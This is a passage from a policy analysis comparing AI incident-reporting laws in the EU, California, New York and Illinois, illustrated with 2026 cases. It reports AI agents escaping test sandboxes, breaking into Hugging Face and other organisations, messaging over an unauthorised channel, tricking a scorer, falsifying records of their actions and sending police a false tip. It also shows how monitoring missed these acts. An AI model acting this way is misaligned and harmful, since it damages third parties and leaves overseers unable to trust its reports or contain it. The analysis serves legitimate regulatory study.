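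The penalties in the Illinois act match New York's, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and injured people cannot sue under the act. The reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and commission outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

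McDermott's reading of how the Illinois law treats small developers is the better one. The May text uses "frontier developer" for incident reports and "large frontier developer" for frameworks and audits. The enacted version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, still distinguishes the two groups in its other duties. New York's law clearly covers large developers, but whether it exempts small ones is less certain. Latham's summary is weak evidence that it does, because the same sentence describes California's law incompletely.

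| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty starts | August 2025 (fines since August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers; small ones uncertain | All frontier developers |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
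| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Detail | Seven items at first, then updates and a root cause analysis | Date, reasons, short statement, whether use was internal | Short report on California's pattern | Date, reasons, short statement |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
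| Published | Nothing required | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 |

EU penalties can be far larger than American ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could in principle face an EU fine of $600 million. California could demand $1 million, which the developer earns in less than half an hour. The cost of the American penalties is unlikely to worry a large developer much, although a public lawsuit by a state attorney general might.

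### When the clock starts

A short deadline has little effect if the developer can choose when it begins. Developers usually learn about an incident in stages. They may hear that someone has died, then that the person had been using their model, and only much later whether the model caused the death.

Under the Code of Practice, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, even if the developer has not established the cause. But the developer must know of the model's connection to the incident, so a news report of a death that doesn't mention the model does not start the period.

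Article 73 is stricter with providers of high-risk systems than the Code is with developers of general-purpose models. Providers must report immediately once they have established that a causal link between the system and the incident exists or is reasonably likely, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. In some cases the 15 days start when the deployer becomes aware, so a hospital that waited a week to tell the provider could use up about half of them. Under the Code, the time limit starts only when the developer becomes aware, which is fairer to the developer but gives nobody else a reason to inform it quickly.

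California's reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the statute does not define discovery. A developer may learn that something terrible has happened well before it determines that the event meets the statute's definition, which can depend on whether it had "lost control" of the model. A developer that wanted more time could argue that it discovered the critical safety incident only when its lawyers finished their analysis, three weeks after it learned of the event. The wording leaves room for that argument, though a court might reject it.

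Illinois leaves less room, because the 72 hours begin when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This test is objective, so the attorney general could show that the developer had those facts on a particular date, even if nobody there had concluded that an incident had occurred. New York's legislature used almost the same phrase in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025.

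The reasonable-belief test seems the best of these for serious incidents. A developer that must report within three days of forming a reasonable belief will sometimes report things that turn out to have another cause, but that is tolerable if the first report is short and the developer can correct it later, as Illinois allows.

### One death, day by day

An invented case shows how the deadlines apply together. A developer that has signed the Code sells an AI agent that runs the heating in large buildings. The agent is built on the developer's own frontier model, which is on sale in the EU and in all three American states. On the night of Monday 1 March 2027, the agent overheats a care home in Lyon, ignores the staff's commands to stop and locks them out of the controls. A resident dies of heatstroke.

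This incident counts as a death under the EU rules and probably as a loss of control that caused a death under the state laws. SB 53's reporting clause does not require the harm to happen in California.

- **Monday 1 March.** The resident dies. The developer has heard nothing, so none of its deadlines has started.
- **Thursday 4 March.** The care home emails the developer to say that the agent would not stop and that a resident has died. The developer now knows that its model was involved and has good reason to suspect that it contributed to the death. The EU's ten days begin.
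- **Monday 8 March.** The developer's logs confirm that the agent ignored the command. The same version is running in 40 other buildings. By now, at the latest, the developer has discovered a critical safety incident, and one that could kill again. California's 15 days, the 72 hours in New York and Illinois and the 24-hour limit for imminent danger are all running.
- **Tuesday 9 March.** The 24 hours end. The developer should have warned an authority that can act, which for the other buildings probably means the local emergency services.
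- **Thursday 11 March.** Reports are due in New York and Illinois.
- **Sunday 14 March.** The initial report is due at the AI Office.
- **Tuesday 23 March.** The report is due in California, 22 days after the death.

The EU's process continues for months. If the developer files its initial report on 14 March, it must send an update by 11 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, it must file the final report by 29 June and keep the related records until at least mid-2032. It does not have to report to the American states again.

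The date on which each reporting period starts is the hardest to determine. An Illinois prosecutor could argue that the email of 4 March already contained enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the report was due on 7 March, before anybody had looked at the logs. The developer might argue to the AI Office that it became aware of the model's involvement only on 8 March, which would give it until 18 March. The prudent course is to count every reporting period from the email, send the states a brief report by 7 March and amend it after checking the logs.

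Most of these duties would not apply if the facts were slightly different. If the resident had died after following a chatbot's bad medical advice, the developer would probably have to report only to the AI Office. If an open-weight model had been running on the care home's own computers, the developer might never have received the email, in which case no reporting deadline would have started.

### What the public gets to see

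The public will see very little of these reports. In the EU, Article 55 makes the information confidential under the Act's general rules on trade secrets and other sensitive material. Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 requires the AI Office to publish or count the reports.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which gives developers some protection against bad publicity. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has similar rules.

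From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual public report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, and send it to the legislature and the governor. The Illinois agency must do the same from 2029 and may recommend changes to the law.

These summaries may be nearly empty, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and California's definition covers only extreme events. If one incident occurs in a year, the office will have nothing to aggregate, and anyone who follows the news could guess which company was involved. The office would have to choose between identifying the developer and saying almost nothing. Including near misses would give the summaries more incidents and make them easier to anonymize, which is another reason to collect reports of near misses.

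*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on California's law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public. If the first summary counts only developers' reports, it will show how often companies reported incidents, which may differ considerably from how often incidents happened.

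### China and the rest of the world

Article 14 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the relevant authorities. The provider must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The article requires prompt action on illegal content but sets no deadline in hours or days.

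China's reporting duty depends on whether the content is lawful, so it covers quite different events from those covered in the EU and the American states. A chatbot's banned political statement could be reportable even if it injured nobody, while the warfarin answer might not be if giving mistaken medical advice broke no content rule. Chinese regulators may therefore learn a good deal about the content models produce but much less about the physical harm they cause.

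*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* looked for reporting duties with a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. It did not cover the United States or China. It found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Only three, two of them from the EU, had both a deadline and a consequence, and 19 had no stated consequence. No jurisdiction it covered outside the EU had a binding duty in force requiring AI providers to report serious incidents.

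Elsewhere, reporting rules mostly apply to companies other than model developers. South Korea has a law on advanced AI models, but its reporting rule is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. That guidance asks for a report when an incident *may* occur, which is earlier than any of the binding laws require. Two of India's guidelines set a six-hour deadline, the shortest in the survey, for reports through an existing system for cybersecurity incidents. Kenya and Singapore have described reporting channels that they have not yet built. India has also proposed an incident database with no threat of penalties, which the survey interprets as a deliberate choice. This approach resembles the American aviation scheme.

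Article 55 is incomplete by the survey's test because it sets no fixed deadline. The survey argues that a duty without one "has no point at which it can be breached", but this goes too far. Regulators and courts often decide whether someone acted without undue delay, and a developer that hid a death for a year plainly would not have. A fixed deadline does make a breach much easier to prove, and it tells an honest developer how soon to report.

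### No federal duty in the United States

As of December 2026, no federal law requires model developers to report AI incidents. Congress is considering bills on frontier AI but has passed none. The federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Michigan and Massachusetts have nonetheless considered bills, so the number of state reporting deadlines could still grow.

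A federal rule could replace much of the reporting under state laws without abolishing those laws. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. The federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving this information. But a developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, even if the standard is only guidance that the federal government cannot enforce.

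The May text of Illinois's bill lets a federal standard replace the state's rules only if the standard also requires independent audits of how large developers assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. A federal law that required reports but not audits could therefore meet California's conditions and still leave developers having to file separately in Illinois within 72 hours.

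## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the reporting laws

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. It was still the first serious test of the new reporting duties, because a developer had lost control of its models and they had harmed another company. California decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. OpenAI did report it to the EU, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

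### How the breach unfolded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs of trouble to training in May. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing.

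The test that led to the breach measured how well models could attack software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its public products, to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents that were stuck got out onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and began breaking into its servers on 10 July. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

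Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, attributing it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged the activity only on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI says it never meant to release the research model. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on other online services.

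The victim had therefore told the public about the breach four days before the developer knew of its own involvement. No reporting period could have started much before 19 July, however strict the law.

### California's definition, element by element

SB 53 was the only one of the three American state laws in force at the time, but the other two share its definition and would have led to the same result.

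Three of the law's four categories do not apply because they require actual harm. The loss-of-control category is the closest of the three, since OpenAI plainly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but it also requires a death or bodily injury.

That leaves the deception category, which has three elements. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the breach might satisfy one or more of them, but they doubted it satisfied all three.

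The statute first requires that a model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July the public could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every means available. Better evidence came on 26 August, when outside investigators reported that agents had tried to trick the software that scored their work and to falsify records of their own actions. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scoring program is different from deceiving OpenAI. That would be a weak defence, because OpenAI uses the scorer and the records to monitor its models, and the statute does not require the model to have fooled a person.

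The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The breach began in an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to elicit hacking, but only on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. They consider this element arguably met, which seems right.

The last element, that the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with no injuries far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the statute addresses. However, the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and the models did both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human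 directed". But showing that such an event can happen does not establish that the risk of 50 deaths has materially risen, and the statute provides no way to measure such an increase.

The state's conclusion that the breach fell short of the threshold is therefore defensible, though the text would also support the opposite answer.

The dates support Arnold and Llerena's complaint that the test is circular. If the breach had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. Evidence of deception became public 22 days later. OpenAI had earlier access to its own records, but reading them would have meant completing much of its investigation.

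Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, and later signed SB 53. Wiener considers that choice a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener has an interest in vindicating the vetoed bill, but the state's decision supports his complaint that SB 53 is too narrow.

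### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company was the first major AI developer to do so. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

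The proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow, covering conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach qualifies. Because of the word "could", the definition would also cover some near misses, such as an attempted break-in that the target's defences stopped.

But OpenAI's wording would still exclude several worrying events because they have no third-party victim. Between 13 and 19 July, for instance, the same agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. That part of the incident would not count by itself. Nor would a theft of OpenAI's model weights, since the confidential information would be OpenAI's own.

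The Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53 because of how the law defines an incident. The extension to models in training and evaluation alone would not have brought the breach under the law. SB 53 already requires developers to state in a report whether an incident involved internal use, so a model is not exempt merely because the public cannot buy it.

OpenAI's request is also in its own interest. Arnold and Llerena observe that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI had already drawn that scrutiny, and a compulsory rule would expose its competitors to it too. This self-interest is no reason to reject the proposal, but it may help explain why the definition resembles the incident OpenAI had just disclosed.

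California had not amended SB 53 by late October, when Assembly members held a hearing on how the law was working and questioned company executives about loss of control over AI agents. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the legislature returned. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign the bills. Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

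### Did the EU require a report?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. It is less clear that the AI Act obliged it to.

The breach does not clearly match any of the four harms in Article 3(49). Nobody died or fell ill, and there is no sign of irreversible damage to infrastructure or property. The agents obtained private data, but OpenAI describes it as limited, so the breach probably falls short of the large-scale interference with rights described in the Commission's draft guidance.

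The better argument for a duty to report is that the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. A multi-day break-in at another company is a serious breach on any ordinary reading. A developer that follows the Code would have had five days to report it, from about 20 July to 25 July.

In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Suppose the agents had escaped onto the internet, spent a week there and left without entering anyone's systems. A regulator would learn almost as much from this about OpenAI's ability to contain its models, yet it would involve none of the four harms and arguably no cybersecurity breach serious enough to count. The same could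 be true of a model that deceived its developer for months during training.

In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that even this breach was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch have the better argument if the Commission's guidelines are a correct reading of the Act, but no court has yet confirmed that reading.

### The research exemption

A more basic objection is that the Act does not cover the episode at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), some lawyers say the breach is beyond the AI Office's reach because OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped.

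The exemption fits the research model well, since OpenAI never planned to release it, but fits GPT-5.6 Sol badly if that model was already on the EU market. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but agents running on Sol copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A test that ends on another company's servers through an unintended escape does not match this definition.

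The Commission can make a stronger argument from Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Recital 115 likewise refers to serious incidents that a model's development causes. The word "development" would be nearly redundant in both places if the Act ignored everything before release. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

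OpenAI could reply that Article 55 applies to the development of models that a company goes on to sell, and that it did not sell the research model. If a court agreed and considered each model separately, the AI Office could have authority over roughly 5% of the attack.

This would be a serious gap, because developers' internal models are likely to be the most dangerous ones. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers often run models internally that are more capable than their public ones, sometimes with fewer safeguards. They expect the difference to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. The exemption exists, for good reasons, to keep regulation out of research, but it is harder to justify once an experiment has damaged a company that never agreed to take part.

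### The AI Office's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed a similar incident, voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a mid-October Euronews report that Constantin describes.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

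In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The reporting duty had been in force for 15 months by then. If it had been working well, the Commission should not have needed to ask how many incidents there had been.

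On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament have urged the EU to use all its powers if necessary, including fines and removing models from the market.

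A formal investigation may not settle when a developer must report an incident, because the known questions mostly concern containment, security and risk assessment, and OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The Commission would find it much harder to avoid the question of the research exemption, since both companies' models were in testing at the time. It may also face the argument that the breach happened before its power to fine developers took effect on 2 August.

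### Three other incidents

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. California's law did not apply to this incident either. In the EU, the incident raises the same two questions as OpenAI's: whether unauthorised access is a serious cybersecurity breach, and whether the research exemption covers it. A ruling on one company would probably decide most of the other's case.

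According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident discovered later, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article acknowledges that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, although the headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules. OpenAI had formally reported the earlier incident, and an outsider cannot tell whether the law required it to treat the two differently.

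In the third, milder case, OpenAI agents edited a public wiki. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) concludes that this fell below the AI Act's threshold. That is almost certainly correct, because editors can usually reverse changes to a wiki, and a few unwanted edits do not injure anyone or destroy property. California would not require a report either. Even OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would probably not cover the case, because a wiki that anyone may edit has no security controls to bypass and its contents are public.

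Requiring a formal report of every unwanted edit would be excessive. Still, an agent that alters a public website without permission has gone beyond its task, as the agents at Hugging Face did, and a developer that sees many such edits has learned something about its model. The wiki case would fit well in periodic summaries of near misses, which current laws do not require.

In each of these cases, the company largely decided what to tell people. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently choose how, when and what to report about AI breakouts in general.

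### What outside investigators added

If California had required a report, OpenAI could have complied with a dated paragraph stating that models under internal evaluation had entered another company's systems and explaining why this qualified as a reportable incident. The state would have learned less from that paragraph than from OpenAI's public announcement.

An investigation in August revealed much more. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including written reasoning, and took no payment.

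The investigation found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. People had previously believed that one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The 700 belonged to a larger group of some 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. The statement "Our models accessed a third party's systems" would be accurate for one agent or for 700, but a regulator would want to respond to the two cases very differently.

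The investigators also found that the agents' most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they treated detection by the scorer as a risk. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

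The agents' motive affects the remedy. If they had mainly been trying to escape, the obvious response would be stronger containment. Agents that will break into a company to pass a test also point to a fault in training, and OpenAI's review found one. A training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. A report that gave only the date and a short description would not have revealed this.

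Agents had deliberately falsified results in more than 7% of the records. The examples the investigators saw were easy to notice and looked like trial runs, so they do not show that the agents could have hidden the attack. But they are the best available evidence on whether the models used deceptive techniques, a requirement of SB 53's deception category.

METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to keep the investigation narrow. It covered the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. It did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

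Only OpenAI has therefore answered several of the questions that Arnold and Llerena raised in July, including how secure the test environment was, how quickly the company detected the breach and whether it had missed earlier warnings. OpenAI has been fairly candid about the warnings, since its account of the missed signs in May reflects badly on the company. But a developer with no obligation to report those signs could have left them out, and the outside investigators would have had no mandate to look for them.

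In the EU, the developer writes the required root cause analysis itself. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training and evaluation. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. The August investigation depended on records that OpenAI had kept and agreed to hand over, and another developer might not keep such records or agree to share them.

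## Why developers detect and report incidents, or fail to

A duty to report works only if the developer notices the incident, and OpenAI noticed the July breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. The developer must also expect to be better off reporting than staying silent, which is doubtful under some current laws.

### How a developer finds out

Developers learn about incidents from automated monitoring, complaints and the businesses that use their models. Only monitoring can keep up with hundreds of millions of users, but it works best on failures that someone has anticipated. For example, developers can train a classifier to flag questions about nerve agents, but harmful back pain advice to someone taking warfarin is harder to catch because it looks like any other polite reply.

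*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with the same number from its other cloud services. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Of the incidents the monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms for generative AI, compared with 3.8% for other services.

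Part of the explanation is that the services were new. About 46% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The monitors also handled failures badly when the service ran normally but the model's output was wrong, and users often noticed these failures first. Such cases made up 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers examined in detail. The rest were degraded performance and failed deployments.

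The study is therefore mainly about outages, which software detects fairly easily. People may well have to report a larger share of incidents that hurt someone than of outages. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since. The 38.3% is a share of only the incidents that were noticed, and the number that went unnoticed is unknown.

Users often complain to a company other than the developer. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If chatbot users behave similarly, most complaints about the warfarin answer would go to the pharmacy chain. The developer would hear about them only if the pharmacy and the app maker both passed them on. Wei and Heim also found that some developers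 had no channel for reports of harm, and that some existing forms had no question about what had happened.

The pharmacy has its own information, such as which customers bought both drugs and which of them later complained of bleeding. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires it to share this information with the developer. A developer could make sharing it a condition of using its model. This would take little effort, but a pharmacy that feared a lawsuit might still not report.

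### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had identified the three break-ins it disclosed that month (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

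The review also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August, while assembling records for METR, in a set of tests that the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

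The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. During that time, a reporting duty that starts at discovery would have required nothing from Anthropic, however serious the event.

Slow detection also explains most of the reporting delay in a smaller case. On 18 July, a Claude model carrying out example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

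But Anthropic had detected the tip only in late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the problem and perhaps two weeks to tell the police. A shorter reporting deadline would have affected only those two weeks.

### The advantage of not knowing

If the duty to report begins when a developer learns of an incident, a developer that monitors closely will have more to report than one that hardly looks, and will seem more dangerous. The careless developer avoids paperwork and bad publicity, and can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

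Differences in how companies learn of incidents distort the figures, as crash reports in the United States show. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In the first data, published in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. Partly for this reason, NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare companies.

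AI developers probably have a stronger incentive than carmakers not to look for incidents, because there may be no other record of an AI incident that the developer misses. A car crash that the manufacturer misses usually still leaves a damaged car, and often a police report.

One remedy is to require a minimum level of monitoring. Anthropic's second search suggests that this is technically feasible even at a very large scale, because a model can do most of the reading. A standard could start from the voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. According to Hoefer, they call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and a reconstruction of what the agents did.

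Such a rule would be easiest to justify for internal tests, which don't affect customers' privacy. If it covered ordinary conversations, companies would have to read more of what people tell a chatbot about their health. A regulator could also check whether a developer monitors its models more easily than how well it does so. Anthropic's first search missed an incident despite being a serious effort. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company even has a reporting system. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

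Another remedy is a "should have known" standard, under which the reporting period starts when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident. A developer would then gain nothing by deliberately not looking. The difficulty is that the developer's care would be judged in hindsight. Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring of its test logs, or a more thorough review of them, could have exposed the problem sooner. A prosecutor could quote that admission as evidence that the report was late, and other companies would then write less candid accounts.

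The two remedies work better together. The law could specify the monitoring it requires and treat a developer as knowing whatever that monitoring would have found. It could also count some information as notice to the developer, even if nobody at the company acted on it. NHTSA's crash order does this with media reports and customer complaints, so a manufacturer cannot delay its duty to report by leaving a complaint unread.

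Neither remedy helps much with open-weight models, because the developer has no logs from private copies, so someone else has to report incidents involving them. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

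### How well do other people report?

Under-reporting is common in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects doctors and others had reported with the number that better surveillance found. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. Even in studies of particular serious reactions, the median was 85%.

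A hospital could easily be worse at reporting harms from AI than harms from drugs, because doctors usually ask patients which medicines they take but may not ask whether a chatbot recommended them. However, an AI developer may have a record of the whole conversation, whereas a drug company does not see the patient take the tablet. If a hospital reported even a vague suspicion, the developer could often check it.

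Aviation has done much better at reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds. A 2015 study by Dolbeer, which Wei and Heim cite, estimated that 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

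The 91% estimate is for a kind of incident that is unusually easy to detect and report. A bird strike often marks the aircraft, several people may see it, and the pilot who reports it has little to be ashamed of. A bad medical answer from an AI model leaves no physical evidence, and the company that reports it is reporting a failure of its own product. The overlapping reporting channels are the part of the aviation system worth copying, because different people also hold different pieces of information about an AI incident.

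Victims can report only the incidents they notice, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Outside researchers can find some of the incidents that victims miss, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for third parties who test models. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, not through the reporting laws.

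### What silence costs: an illustration

A developer that has found an incident still has to decide whether to report it. Suppose a large frontier developer discovers a reportable incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it would cost $5 million in legal fees, outside investigators and lost business. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will find out even if it doesn't report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as it is in California. The other figures are invented.

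- **Reporting:** $5 million.
- **Staying silent:** 20% × $1 million = $200,000.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million, while staying silent carries a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine in California. The expected fine is $200,000, so silence is 25 times cheaper. Counting only the fine, silence would remain cheaper even if discovery were certain. But a developer that is found out would probably bear the $5 million as well. The expected cost of silence would then be 20% × $6 million, or $1.2 million, and reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeded 83%.

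The result is different in the EU. If the developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, and a 20% chance of paying it makes the expected fine $120 million. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing report, but even a fine of $30 million, a twentieth of the maximum, would make the expected fine $6 million, which is still more than the cost of reporting.

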